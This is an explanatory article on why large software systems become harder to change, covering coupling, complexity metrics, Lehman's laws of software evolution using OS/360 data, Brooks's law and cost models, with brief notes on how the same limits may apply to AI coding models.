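# Growing complexity and diminishing returns in large software systems

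## Why large programs become harder to change

Large programs tend to become harder and more expensive to change as they grow. A feature that takes one programmer a day in the first year of a project may take a team several weeks in the tenth, and is more likely to break something else. Engineers at companies such as IBM were running into this problem by the 1960s. Many well-known ideas in software engineering concern it, including Lehman's laws of software evolution, Brooks's law that adding people to a late project makes it later, and technical debt, or shortcuts that make later changes harder until someone fixes them.

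In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves used the term "complexity brake" for the claim that each further improvement to a complex system takes more effort than the last, so that progress slows. Their argument was about brain research, and The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) set it against Ray Kurzweil's forecast of ever faster technological returns. Whether the brake applies to software matters for AI because AI models now write programs, and their successors are partly made of programs. If complexity slows every designer, it will slow these models too, but it may not if it slows people because they forget things and have to explain so much to one another.

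### Modules, interfaces and coupling

The source code of a large program can run to millions of lines in thousands of files. To keep it manageable, programmers divide it into modules. *Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) defined a module as a named run of program statements that other parts of the system can call by name. A module's interface is what those other parts need to know to use it, which includes its name, the data it takes and the data it returns. A billing module that calls a tax module depends on it. If a programmer changes the tax module to return a percentage instead of an amount, the bills will be wrong. Programmers call such a breakage a regression and guard against it with a test suite, a collection of automatic checks they run after each change.

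Coupling is the degree to which a change in one module forces changes in others. Stevens and colleagues give a small example of the damage it does. One module fetches the next command that a user types at a terminal. It calls a line reader, which reads from the terminal whose address is stored inside the command module. A programmer then adds a module that fetches data from a different terminal using the same line reader. Redirecting the reader requires overwriting the address inside the command module, which then takes its commands from the wrong terminal. Restoring the old address afterwards does not fix the fault if both modules can run at once. If the original programmer had made callers pass the address to the line reader as an input, adding the new module would not have affected the existing ones.

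A shop's order system might have ten modules for pricing, billing, shipping, stock and so on, and the owner might want to add a discount for returning customers. In a loosely coupled version of the program, only the pricing module works out prices, and the other nine call it and use the result. The programmer only has to change the pricing module and run the tests. In a tightly coupled version, all ten modules read and write a shared variable called "price". Billing adds tax to it, shipping compares it with an insurance threshold, and stock uses it to look up the product in the catalogue, which worked as long as everything sold at the catalogue price. The programmer now has to read all ten modules to find out which ones rely on the undiscounted price, and fixing one may break another that had seemed to work.

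Stevens and colleagues quantified the difference. A program with *M* modules has *M*(*M* − 1) ordered pairs, counted in both directions because each module in a pair can disturb the other. If the modules share *N* variables, there are *N* × *M*(*M* − 1) direct paths along which a change or an error can travel. Three modules that share 25 variables have 150 such paths, and the shop's ten modules have 90 for the price alone. An eleventh module would add 20 paths for each shared variable, and a 101st would add 200, so the burden of adding a module grows with the size of the program. If modules meet only through interfaces, a new module that calls two others adds two connections whether the program has ten modules or a thousand. The formula counts possible paths, most of which will never carry an error, so it is a better measure of how much a careful programmer has to rule out than of how many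 faults to expect.

When a change to one module breaks another, the repair is itself a change that can break more modules. The total work can therefore rise sharply as a program gains modules. Suppose that every edit to a module has a one-in-twenty chance of breaking each of the others. With ten modules, an edit leads on average to 9/20 of a further edit, which leads to others in turn, for a total of 1/(1 − 9/20), or about 1.8 edits per intended change. With twenty modules, the total is 1/(1 − 19/20), or 20. With twenty-one, each repair causes one new fault on average, and the expected number of edits has no limit. Real programs are not this uniform, and the chance of breakage depends partly on how the modules connect and partly on how well the programmer foresees the consequences of an edit.

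### Measuring size and complexity

The simplest and crudest measure of a real program is its number of lines of code. Sturtevant (2013), in the MIT doctoral thesis *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, argues that this count is a reasonable guide to the effort that goes into a program, other things being equal, but a bad way to reward individual programmers, who can easily pad their code.

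A program's length is a poor guide to how many different things it can do when it runs. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, gave the example of a 50-line program that consists of 25 yes-or-no decisions in a row. Each decision doubles the number of routes through the program, so there are 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million. Testers would probably try only a small fraction of them. McCabe proposed measuring cyclomatic complexity instead, which is the number of decisions plus one. This is the number of basic routes that can be combined to produce all the others. The 50-line program scores 26, while a program with a thousand statements and no decisions scores 1. McCabe suggested an upper limit of 10 per module. He also ranked 24 subroutines from a graphics system by score and found that the order closely matched the project members' own ranking by reliability, though they had picked those subroutines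 because they were troublesome.

In *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* (1988), Shepperd objected that such a count leaves out much of what makes a program hard to follow. It gives a decision nested inside four others the same weight as one that stands alone, and it excludes the program's data. Splitting a program up even makes the score worse, because each new subroutine adds one to the total. A program that scores 30 will score 34 after a programmer moves parts of it into four simpler subroutines, unless the split also removes duplicated code.

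Branch counts are often an indirect measure of code length. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) reports about one decision for every four executable lines in a mature software library, a fit so close (adjusted R² of 0.93) that either number could substitute for the other. It found no support in that library for a link between conventional measures of this kind and defects. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes McCabe's number as still the most widely used measure of code complexity. It also cites an earlier finding by El Emam and colleagues that most measures in a standard set for object-oriented code lost their link with faults once the researchers controlled for size. The evidence is mixed, however, because other studies that Sturtevant reviews found more defects per line where branch counts were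 high.

The problems in the shop came from links between modules, which counts of lines or branches don't capture. Sturtevant used a method by MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak that maps which source files use which, then follows those links to find every file that a change might reach through intermediaries. The method also identifies a core, the largest group of files that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly. These maps contain only the links that appear in the code. Two modules that both assume the same date format are coupled even if no line in either refers to the other. Links also differ in strength. Stevens and colleagues thought a simple index of coupling would be hard to devise, because it matters how complicated a connection is, whether it refers to something inside the other module, and what passes along it.

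### Essential and accidental complexity

Better tools or a cleaner design can remove only some of this difficulty. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) distinguished essential from accidental complexity, a distinction most later writers have used. Essential complexity belongs to the problem. A payroll program, for example, has to handle every exemption in the tax code, whatever language it is written in. Accidental complexity comes from tools, languages and past choices. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, eliminating it speeds up programming by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). If *a* is one half, programming becomes twice as fast. A tenfold gain requires a share of nine tenths, and Brooks doubted that so much accidental work remained, because high-level languages, which spare programmers the details of the machine, had by most accounts already increased productivity at least fivefold.

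Brooks also held that essential complexity grows faster than size. Programmers who find two similar parts merge them into one subroutine, so a larger program has more kinds of parts as well as more parts. He wrote that in most cases these parts interact in a nonlinear way, but he offered no measurements. Judging by the arithmetic of the shop, the growth seems to depend a good deal on the design.

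Brooks's limit on productivity gains applies to tools that leave the essential work to people, not to a designer that does the essential work itself, only faster. What counts as essential also depends on how much the designer is free to change. Brooks included the arbitrary rules a program must follow to fit other people's systems, because redesigning the program alone could not remove them. Someone who could redesign both the program and those systems might remove many of these rules.

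### Two explanations of a slowdown

The interaction explanation for why large programs slow down the people who work on them is that a program's parts affect one another. The number of possible effects rises faster than the number of parts, and any designer has to deal with them. The human-limits explanation attributes the slowdown to the programmers, who forget what they wrote and can attend to only a few things at a time. They spend hours explaining their work to colleagues, and when they leave, they take much of their knowledge with them. They are also expensive, so firms put off repairs that would pay for themselves if labour were cheap.

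Sturtevant makes a similar distinction between complex systems, whose parts interact in ways that produce unexpected behaviour, and complicated ones, which exceed what any one person can understand. Most large programs are both. According to a British Royal Academy of Engineering report he cites, a large software project is lucky if one person in 50 has anything like an overall understanding of it. Brooks includes both kinds of problem among the consequences of complexity. He lists side effects and program states too numerous to enumerate, as well as poor communication within teams and so much to learn that staff turnover becomes a disaster.

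Because the causes are mixed, most evidence fits more than one explanation. Sturtevant studied eight successive versions of one firm's product and found that differences in how tangled the files were could account for a 50% drop in productivity (measured in lines of code produced), a threefold rise in defect density and a tenfold rise in staff turnover. These are associations within a single company, and they fit the interaction and human-limits explanations equally well. Tangled files have more links to get wrong, but they are also harder to keep in one's head and drive people to quit. An older experiment by Curtis and colleagues, which Sturtevant also describes, points more towards the human-limits explanation. Program length and branch counts correlated with programmers' accuracy and speed only when the programmers were inexperienced and the code was unstructured and had no comments. Experienced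 programmers seem to see larger patterns in the code, much as a chess master does on a board, so the same code burdened them less.

The interaction and human-limits explanations predict different outcomes when a faster designer with a larger memory takes over. On the interaction explanation, speed helps but the slowdown returns. In the tightly coupled shop, the work of adding a module grows in proportion to the number of modules already there. A designer ten times as fast could let the program grow to ten times its size before the next module took as long as it does today, and later modules would take even longer. Because the total work grows with the square of the program's size, this designer would build a program only about three times as large in the same total time. On the human-limits explanation, the extra work comes from forgetting, meetings and departures, so a designer that remembers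 the whole program and never leaves should add the thousandth module with about as much effort as the tenth.

People did the work in nearly all the historical cases, but those cases can still help distinguish the effects of interaction from those of human limits. If a slowdown follows the number of links and persists in a small, stable team that knows its code well, that is evidence for interaction. The evidence points to human limits if the slowdown follows the size of the team or begins when key people leave while the code stays the same. Machine time also helps distinguish them, because if each change triggers hours of automatic tests, a designer with a better memory would still have to wait for them. A redesign that cuts links and speeds up the same team is weaker evidence for interaction than it seems, because fewer links also leave the team less to remember.

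*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) offers some early evidence from AI models, which produced 1,455 candidate changes while restructuring code from 150 source files. The researchers' checks rated a larger share of changes high-risk in files that were more exposed to the rest of the code. Seven of ten file characteristics were also associated with more broken callers, meaning code elsewhere that relied on the file and no longer worked. The effects were small to medium. The interaction explanation predicts this pattern, but the pattern arises partly because a file that more code relies on has more callers that can break. The paper also cautions that a high-risk rating does not show that a change was wrong.

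Limited memory can also constrain AI models. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) reports that models' success at reproducing real changes to open-source projects first rose with file size, as they had more of the relevant code to work from, and then fell, as they had more to keep track of. The models included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the file size at which success began to fall is a poor guide to current models. This rise and fall suggests a case between the two explanations, in which the cost of a change stays roughly flat until the code it might affect no longer fits in the designer's memory, and then climbs. A loosely coupled program would reach that point later, because the designer needs to keep in mind only a module and its interfaces, however large the rest of the program has become.

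## OS/360 and Lehman's laws of software evolution

OS/360, the operating system for IBM's main line of computers from the mid-1960s, gave researchers their first long record of how a large program changes between releases. In 1968 IBM asked Meir Lehman, one of its researchers, to find out how productive its programmers were, because managers at rival Bell Labs had been boasting about theirs. According to Salon's *A unified theory of software evolution* (2002), a profile of Lehman, the programmers were writing code at a steady rate but spending less and less time debugging each module. Lehman doubted that they had learned to write code without errors, and predicted that IBM would soon need a successor to OS/360. Executives largely ignored his report. By 1971 developers were struggling to add virtual memory, which lets programs use more memory than the machine physically has, and IBM eventually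 split the system in two.

### The OS/360 data

Lehman and his colleague Laszlo Belady fitted formulas to the release records. *A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976) used 21 sets of observations. The main figures for each release were its date, its size in modules and the number of modules that programmers had "handled", or worked on, while preparing it. Belady and Lehman used the share of modules handled as a measure of complexity, since changes to a well-structured program tend to stay in one place. They called this measure "clearly inadequate", partly because it also depends on the kind of work a release involves.

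The size of the system followed a straight line, with about 200 more modules in each release. The share of modules handled rose faster and faster. It fitted the formula 0.14 + 0.0012*R*², where *R* is the number of the release in sequence. The pace of work stayed at about 11 modules a day, even though IBM changed its tools, methods and staffing levels. Combining the three fits gives a rough idea of how much work each release took:

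| Release | Modules in the system | Share handled | Modules handled | Days at 11 modules a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,760 | 17% | 300 | 27 |
| 10 | 2,760 | 26% | 720 | 65 |
| 20 | 4,760 | 62% | 2,950 | 268 |

On these trend lines, releases 5 and 20 each add about 200 modules, but release 20 takes ten times as much work. For each module they add, programmers handle about one and a half modules in release 5 and about 15 in release 20. Overall, the system therefore grew steadily from release to release but more and more slowly from year to year. Individual releases strayed from the trend, and the actual release 20 added more than 400 modules. The days are approximate because IBM often worked on several releases at once. The curve for the share of modules handled can't continue past about release 27, where it reaches 100%.

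These figures are consistent with a complexity brake, but they do not establish the cause. A programmer may have to work on a module because a neighbouring one has changed or because an earlier repair was careless. Belady and Lehman suspected that carelessness played a part. When programmers worked faster than usual, they also handled a larger share of the system than the trend predicted, which suggested that teams under pressure were fixing the symptoms of faults rather than the causes. Belady and Lehman did not consider this correlation conclusive, because they had calculated both measures from the same count of modules.

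They also found what looked like a limit on safe growth. Most releases added fewer than about 400 modules, and the three that added more all went badly. IBM had to follow the first with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two missed deadlines and performed disappointingly, and after the last of them, release 20, the system was split into successors that Lehman and Ramil, in *Evolution in Software and Related Areas*, name as VS/1 and VS/2. The limit hardly changed in almost a decade, despite better tools and growing experience, so Belady and Lehman attributed it to the program and the organisation together. They argued in part that in-house tests can't reproduce everything customers do, so if a team changes too much between releases, undiscovered faults build up and become entangled. However, three bad releases are weak evidence for a threshold, and virtual memory may have been an unusually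 demanding addition.

### Adding features or fighting complexity

Belady and Lehman modelled a team with a fixed budget. It can spend the budget on "progressive" work, such as new features and repairs, or on "antiregressive" work, such as restructuring and documentation, which keeps the program manageable. Skipping antiregressive work raises the team's later costs.

If every four hours of progressive work require one hour of upkeep, a team with 100 hours a week can do all its upkeep and spend 80 hours on progress indefinitely. A team that skips upkeep gets 100 hours of progress in the first week, but then spends more and more time coping with the resulting disorder. Once that takes over 20 hours a week, this team makes less progress than the first. Belady and Lehman simulated managers who neglect upkeep until progress drops, order a burst of it and then neglect it again. The simulation reproduced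 the ups and downs in OS/360's growth, and complexity still rose in the long run. Belady and Lehman thought it was hard to motivate people to do upkeep because it brings no immediate benefit.

A second model concerns whether a team of constant size can keep a program growing forever. The team has *h* hours of work a day. Adding a module takes *E* hours and repairing an error takes *R* hours, and each hour of work introduces *F* new errors. The time left after repairs is *h*(1 − *RF*), so the program grows by *h*(1 − *RF*)/*E* modules a day, however large it is. But if each existing module also gives rise to *D* errors a day, a program of *m* modules grows by only

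(*h*(1 − *RF*) − *RDm*) / *E*

modules a day. Growth stops when *m* reaches *h*(1 − *RF*)/(*RD*), because repairs then take up all the team's time. If a team has 100 hours a day, loses a fifth of them to errors in its current work and spends 0.02 hours a day on repairs for each existing module, the program can't grow past 80/0.02, or 4,000 modules. A team twice as large could reach 8,000. If the firm then halved the team, the program would be too large for those who remained and errors would pile up.

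In this model, a designer who works ten times as fast still hits a ceiling, though a higher one. There is no ceiling if *D* is zero, so it matters why a larger program should produce more errors. The interaction explanation would attribute the extra errors to links between modules, and the human-limits explanation to programmers who have forgotten what the older modules do. The model works the same way under either explanation.

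### The eight laws

Lehman presented three laws of software evolution, based on OS/360 alone, in a 1974 lecture at Imperial College London. He added two laws in 1978 and three in 1996, when he also revised the others for the last time. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) traces the laws' history after the 1974 lecture.

The laws originally covered only "large" programs, which Lehman defined as those needing at least two levels of management. In 1980 he dropped size as the criterion and distinguished programs by their purpose. An S-type program, such as a routine that sorts numbers, only has to meet a fixed specification. The laws apply only to E-type programs, such as payroll systems, which serve some activity in the real world and so have requirements that keep changing.

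| Law | First stated | What it holds in its 1996 form | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Continuing change | 1974 | Developers must keep adapting a program, or it becomes less and less satisfactory to use. | Near-definition |
| II. Increasing complexity | 1974 | Changes make a program more complex and harder to develop further, unless developers work to prevent this. | Observation with an exception built in |
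| III. Self regulation | 1974 | Feedback regulates how a program evolves overall. | Interpretation of observed trends |
| IV. Conservation of organizational stability | 1978 | An organisation's work rate on a program tends to stay constant over the program's life, or over phases of it. | Observation |
| V. Conservation of familiarity | 1978 | The need to stay familiar with a program generally limits how fast it grows. | Observation with an explanation |
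| VI. Continuing growth | 1996 | A program must keep gaining functions to keep its users satisfied. | Near-definition |
| VII. Declining quality | 1996 | A program's quality will seem to decline unless developers rigorously adapt it to changes in its surroundings. | Near-definition |
| VIII. Feedback system | 1996 | The process that changes a program is a feedback system with many levels, loops and participants. | Interpretation |

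The law of continuing change follows almost directly from the definition of "E-type" programs, which Lehman and Ramil describe as ones that people must keep changing if they are to remain satisfactory. The law of continuing growth adds that some of these changes must be new functions. Declining quality is much the same claim from the user's side, and Herraiz and colleagues call it a corollary of the other laws. Increasing complexity is a more substantial claim, but a program that becomes simpler doesn't refute it if someone worked to simplify it. The fourth and fifth laws are about the pace of work and growth, and could more easily turn out to be false.

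Lehman told Salon that audiences often complained he had told them nothing new. He replied that there was no shame in stating the obvious when nobody else was doing so.

### The inverse-square model

In 1996 the computer scientist Władysław Turski proposed a formula for how growth slows:

*S*(*i* + 1) = *S*(*i*) + *E* / *S*(*i*)²

Here *S*(*i*) is the size of release *i* in modules, and *E* is a constant representing the effort put into each release. The formula follows if every release gets the same effort and the effort of adding a module is proportional to the number of pairs of modules that might affect each other. There are about *S*² ordered pairs when *S* is large, so dividing the effort by *S*² gives the number of modules the team can add.

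If a program has 1,000 modules and the next release adds 100, *E* is 100 × 1,000², or 100 million. At 2,000 modules, a release adds 100 million/2,000², or 25. When the increments are small compared with the whole, the formula is close to the differential equation d*S*/d*i* = *E*/*S*², whose solution is *S*³ = *S*₀³ + 3*Ei*, where *S*₀ is the starting size. After many releases the starting size hardly matters, and the program grows roughly as the cube root of the release number. Growing from 1,000 to 2,000 modules takes about 23 releases, and from 2,000 to 4,000 about 187. Ten times the effort per release would eventually produce a program only about 2.2 times as large in the same number of releases.

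Growth slows more sharply under Turski's formula than in the tightly coupled shop. The square in the formula amounts to assuming that the team has to reconsider every pair of modules whenever it adds a module. If the team only had to check the new module against each existing one, as in the shop, the increment would be *E*/*S*, and the program would grow as the square root of the release number.

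The evidence for the formula comes from later programs, because OS/360 grew in a straight line from release to release. FEAST, a research project that Lehman began in the 1990s, collected data on six systems. Growth slowed in five of them, and Lehman and Ramil report that the inverse-square formula and several other models fitted these five closely. But in four of the five, growth picked up again partway through. For one large real-time system, they fitted separate curves before and after the recovery. If size alone had slowed growth, it would not have recovered at that point, since the program was larger than ever. Lehman and Ramil suggest that the program, the way people worked on it or its surroundings must have changed. They attribute the slowdown "at least in part" to growing complexity, and cite simulations in which a team that spends enough on upkeep can keep growth close to linear.

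### What people can master

Lehman's own explanation of the slowdown depended heavily on the limits of what people can understand. Belady and Lehman suggest in *The Characteristics of Large Systems* that a program becomes large when one person can no longer fully understand it. A second person then has to join and communicate with the first. At around eight people the team needs a second level of management, and by then nobody understands the whole program. Yet anyone who changes it has to work on the smallest details and know how they affect everything else. Firms made this harder by giving repairs to newcomers, who knew the program least, and by cutting documentation first when a project fell behind.

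Under the law of conservation of familiarity, this limits growth. Each release changes what developers and users need to know, and they need time to catch up before the next one. If this learning time is what slows growth, a designer that learned the new code faster could safely make larger changes.

The OS/360 figures fit both explanations of the slowdown. The pace of 11 modules a day didn't rise when staffing changed, which suggests a limit in the organisation and fits Brooks's account of the same project. But the share of modules handled kept rising, as it would if coupling were spreading each change through more of the code. Belady and Lehman found steady work rates in four other systems, including about six modules a day for IBM's smaller operating system, DOS, and eight for a military stock control system. They expected nearly all programming projects to show the same pattern.

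Belady and Lehman's other evidence has the same problem of mixed causes. At Bell Labs, two groups of 83 and 60 programmers working on control programs each produced about 500 to 600 words of program per person per year. Groups of 9 and 13 working on a compiler and a similar translation program produced over 2,200. The control programs had more modules and more varied functions, but they also had far larger teams. Belady and Lehman wrote that no one was certain how much of the difference came from complexity and how much from team size.

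One cause of extra work in their account was that customers often declined repairs they didn't need, so several versions of a module remained in use at once. If module B existed in two versions, a repair to module A might also need two, one to work with each. Even a designer with a perfect memory would have to produce and test both.

Belady and Lehman concluded that there was a limit to the size of software systems "in their present form". Release 21 of OS/360 had about 6,300 modules and 3.46 million statements. By 2002 Salon put programs such as Windows and Solaris at 30 to 50 million lines. Any such limit must therefore have risen considerably as tools, design and organisation changed.

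### Tests on other programs

The software researcher Derek Jones argues that the OS/360 data would be dismissed today. In Shape of Code's *Three books discuss three small data sets* (2019), Jones counts only 19 releases in the data and says that the laws have not held up against the far larger amount of data now available from open-source projects. Jones also considers the laws too vague to disprove and useless for prediction. Belady and Lehman themselves urged "extreme care" with so few data points, though they reported similar trends in a second IBM operating system and in a system from outside IBM.

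In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (2011), Neamtiu, Xie and Chen tested all eight laws on nine open-source C programs, including the mail server Sendmail and the file-sharing program Samba. Their data covered 705 releases and a combined 108 years of development. They chose one or more measures for each law and ran statistical tests on each program. Only continuing change and continuing growth held for all nine programs on every measure. The laws of organisational stability, familiarity and declining quality failed every reported test.

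Some of these failures are weaker evidence against Lehman's laws than they seem. To test whether the number of changes per day stayed constant, Neamtiu and colleagues compared the real figures with a series that had no variation. OS/360's own work rate rose and fell around its average, so it might well have failed this test too. The researchers also measured the work of whole open-source projects, which tend to gain developers over time, whereas Lehman had formulated the law for commercial teams of roughly stable size.

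The results for increasing complexity depend on the measure. Total branch counts and total coupling through shared data rose in all nine programs, as expected in growing programs. But when Neamtiu and colleagues divided coupling by the number of possible pairs of modules, it rose in only one. This ratio can fall even when the average module has more couplings. If a program goes from 10 modules with 9 couplings to 100 modules with 495, the share of possible pairs that are coupled falls from 20% to 10%, while the number of couplings per module rises more than fivefold. A programmer who changes one module would probably notice the rise more than the fall.

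They also tested whether program size grew with the cube root of the release number, as Turski's formula implies. The two were associated in all nine programs, but almost any steadily growing program would pass that test. A stricter test was whether growth slowed at the rate a cube root implies. Only one program passed when they measured size in lines of code, two when they counted modules, and three when they counted functions.

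Herraiz and colleagues compared nine sets of results on open-source software, including those of Neamtiu and colleagues. All nine supported Lehman's law of continuing change, but eight were evidence against his law of increasing complexity. The exception was a qualitative review of eight projects. In the largest study, Koch examined 8,621 projects on the hosting site SourceForge. Most grew at a steady or falling rate, as Lehman's laws predict, but about 40% grew faster and faster. The accelerating projects were usually large and had many contributors, while two thirds of the sample had a single developer. Herraiz and colleagues point out that abandoned projects would also have counted as slowing down.

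They conclude that complexity doesn't seem to make further changes harder. Most of the evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because several of the studies measured only size. A project that keeps attracting programmers can grow faster even as each change takes more work. To find out whether changes take more work than they used to, researchers would also need to know how much work went into them.

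One early result of this kind was the accelerating growth of the Linux kernel, which Lehman called an anomaly. He objected that his critics had counted lines of code, whereas he had counted modules. Herraiz and colleagues answer that studies covering thousands of programs have found the two measures comparable. The unit of time may matter more, because Lehman usually measured growth per release and many later researchers measured it over calendar time. OS/360 grew steadily from release to release, but its growth slowed over calendar time. A project that releases more and more often could grow less with each release but more each year.

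Other defenders, such as Fernández-Ramil and colleagues, argue that the laws act together, so researchers can't isolate any one of them by observing projects and should also use simulations. Simulations in the FEAST project supported seven of the eight laws. However, a simulation that starts from Lehman's assumptions about feedback can only show that those assumptions are consistent with observed growth.

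A 1988 doctoral thesis by Pirzada, which Herraiz and colleagues describe, comes closer to separating the effects of the program from those of the people working on it. Pirzada compared three branches of the Unix operating system. The commercial branch's growth slowed, as Lehman's laws predict, while the research branch grew rapidly and the academic branch grew faster and faster. All three came from the same original program, so the difference was probably due in part to how people worked on them. Pirzada blamed commercial pressure for the deterioration of the code. The commercial versions covered only 1983 to 1986, a short period for judging a trend.

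Chris Landauer, a computer scientist at the Aerospace Corporation, told Salon that he was impressed by Lehman's data but wondered whether so many programs followed similar curves for a "sociological" reason: programmers would rather add new code than repair or replace what is there. If so, programs become more complex largely because people skip the work of simplifying them, which Lehman's second law allows as an exception to growing complexity.

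## Brooks's law and the cost of coordinating programmers

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360 at IBM. When the project fell behind schedule he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, he drew from this what programmers now call Brooks's law: adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks admitted that this was an "outrageous oversimplification". Twenty years later, according to Steve McConnell's *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999), he still thought it "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth", meaning a rough first guess. Managers often ignore it. In a British study that McConnell cites, about half the managers of projects that had overrun their budgets or schedules by more than 30% had tried adding staff.

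### Training, dividing and talking

Brooks gave three main reasons for the law. Newcomers need training, some work is hard to divide, and larger teams spend more time communicating.

Suppose three programmers have nine person-months of work left, which will take them three months, and their manager adds two people. For the first month the newcomers produce nothing and one of the original three only trains them, so the team gets through two person-months of work. Five people then finish the other seven in 1.4 months, and the project takes 2.4 months instead of three. But the manager also has to divide the work of three people among five. If this means redoing and retesting finished code, and that adds three person-months of work, the project takes three months, as it would have without the new people.

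More generally, suppose a team has *T* months of work left and gains *k* people. Training lasts *t* months and occupies *m* of the original programmers, and redividing the work costs *c* person-months. The project finishes later than it would have without the newcomers if

(*k* + *m*)*t* + *c* > *kT*

The left side is the work lost by adding the newcomers, and the right side is the work they could do in *T* months if they needed no training. In the example, which assumes that redividing the work takes no time, adding two people causes a delay only if the team has less than a month and a half to go. The law is therefore more likely to hold near the end of a project than at the start. Brooks's own example, quoted in Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law*, also begins with three programmers. He left the calculation "as an exercise for the reader", but had no doubt that repeatedly adding people would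 result in a later and worse product than giving the original three more time.

Other work must be done in sequence, however many people there are. Nobody can test a repair before someone has written it. If a job would take one person 50 months, and 10 of those months are sequential work while *n* people can share the rest evenly, the job takes 10 + 40/*n* months. Ten people need 14 months, forty need 11, and no team can finish in less than 10.

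People most often attribute Brooks's law to communication. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, each of which may need to talk. Ten people form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225, so a team five times as large has about 27 times as many. If every pair needs an hour a week and everyone works 40 hours, the team has *n*(41 − *n*) hours left for programming. That is 310 hours for ten people, 420 for twenty and only 40 for forty. Beyond about twenty people, each new member would reduce the team's total programming time.

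The full count applies only if everyone has to talk to everyone else. If fifty people work in five groups of ten, and only the group leaders talk across groups, there are 5 × 45 + 10, or 235 channels. Written specifications also reduce the need to talk, since fifty people can read a decision that one of them has written down. But dividing a team this way works only if the program divides along similar lines, a connection programmers know as Conway's law. If changes to one group's modules keep breaking another's, members of both groups will have to talk.

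### Cost formulas and economies of scale

The standard formula for a diseconomy of scale, a cost that rises faster than the size of the product, comes from the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981:

effort = *a* × size^*b*

Effort is in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. Boehm based the model on 63 projects and gave different constants for three kinds of project.

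| Kind of project | *a* | *b* | Person-months for 10,000 lines | Person-months for 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic: small teams doing familiar work | 2.4 | 1.05 | 27 | 302 |
| Semi-detached: between the other two | 3.0 | 1.12 | 40 | 521 |
| Embedded: tight constraints from hardware and other systems | 3.6 | 1.20 | 57 | 904 |

With *b* = 1.20, a program ten times as large takes 10^1.20, or about 16, times the effort, so each line takes about 1.6 times as much. Effort rises much more slowly with size than in the tightly coupled shop, so a designer ten times as fast could write an embedded program almost seven times as large in the same time, rather than about three times as large. Larger programs usually have larger teams, so the exponent does not separate the effects of coordination from those of links between modules.

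Other researchers often found exponents below 1, which would mean that larger projects take less effort per line. Jørgensen and Kitchenham, in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, cite a survey of twelve studies with exponents from 0.66 to 1.49, eight of them below 1. They argue that these results are partly due to the usual statistical method, in which researchers plot the logarithm of effort against the logarithm of size and take the slope of the best-fitting line as *b*. Researchers could equally well predict size from effort. Both lines would imply the same *b* if the logarithms were perfectly correlated, but with a correlation of *r* their slopes multiply to *r*² instead of 1.

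If the logarithms of effort and size vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, predicting effort from size gives a slope of 0.8, so a project ten times as large seems to take only 6.3 times the effort. Predicting size from effort also gives a slope of 0.8, but this implies that effort grows as size^1.25, so the larger project seems to take 18 times the effort. The same data can therefore suggest either conclusion. Jørgensen and Kitchenham found such contradictions in several of the ten data sets they examined, and warned against using these exponents to decide whether software has economies or diseconomies of scale. Random errors in measuring size lower the slope when effort is predicted from size, so they can't by themselves explain COCOMO's exponents above 1. But if large projects also tend to be harder in other ways, that could raise the slope.

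A single exponent also means that the effect of size never changes direction. Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, instead allowed unit costs to fall among smaller projects and rise among larger ones. They called the turning point the "most productive scale size" and found that it varied widely between settings.

One plausible reason for a turning point is that every project requires some fixed effort, such as setting up tools. If this takes 10 person-months and the rest of the work takes 2 × size^1.20 person-months, with size in thousands of lines, the effort per line is lowest at about 15,000 lines. Doubling the fixed effort moves the turning point to about 26,000 lines, even though the program is no easier to write.

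Maintenance projects can grow large before productivity starts to fall. Banker, Slaughter and colleagues studied maintenance projects at one organisation and found that 90% of them were smaller than the most productive size. They suggested combining small modifications into larger planned releases. Belady and Lehman had warned against releases that changed too much of OS/360 at once. Both could be right, since a release can be too small to justify its fixed overhead or too large to test properly.

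### Testing Brooks's law

Managers can't easily run the same project twice with different numbers of staff, so Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick built a simulation model in which hiring, training, communication and progress affect one another over time. In *The dynamics of software project staffing*, Abdel-Hamid (1989) applied it to an actual project to test how far people and months were interchangeable. He and Madnick concluded from the model that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but doesn't always make it later. In *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, Abdel-Hamid found that the rates at which people leave, arrive and settle in could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including how long newcomers take to become useful.

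Data from QSM, a company that sells software for estimating projects, indirectly supports Brooks's law. Projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average, but they cost much more and had more defects. Large teams finished small projects somewhat faster, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. The support is indirect because a team that was large from the start avoids much of the disruption of adding people late.

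Open-source projects provide far more data, since their records show who changed what and when. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. For each five-day window in a project's history, they compared the number of active programmers with the number of commits, or sets of changes submitted together. On average, output grew as the 4/3 power of the number of active programmers, so doubling the group multiplied output by about 2.5.

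Sornette and colleagues proposed two explanations. One commit may prompt others, and a larger group is more likely to include one of the few people who produce a very large share of the work. The first explanation makes the finding look less favourable to large groups, because one of their examples is a mistake that somebody else fixes. Both commits count as output, so a group that made and repaired more mistakes would look more productive.

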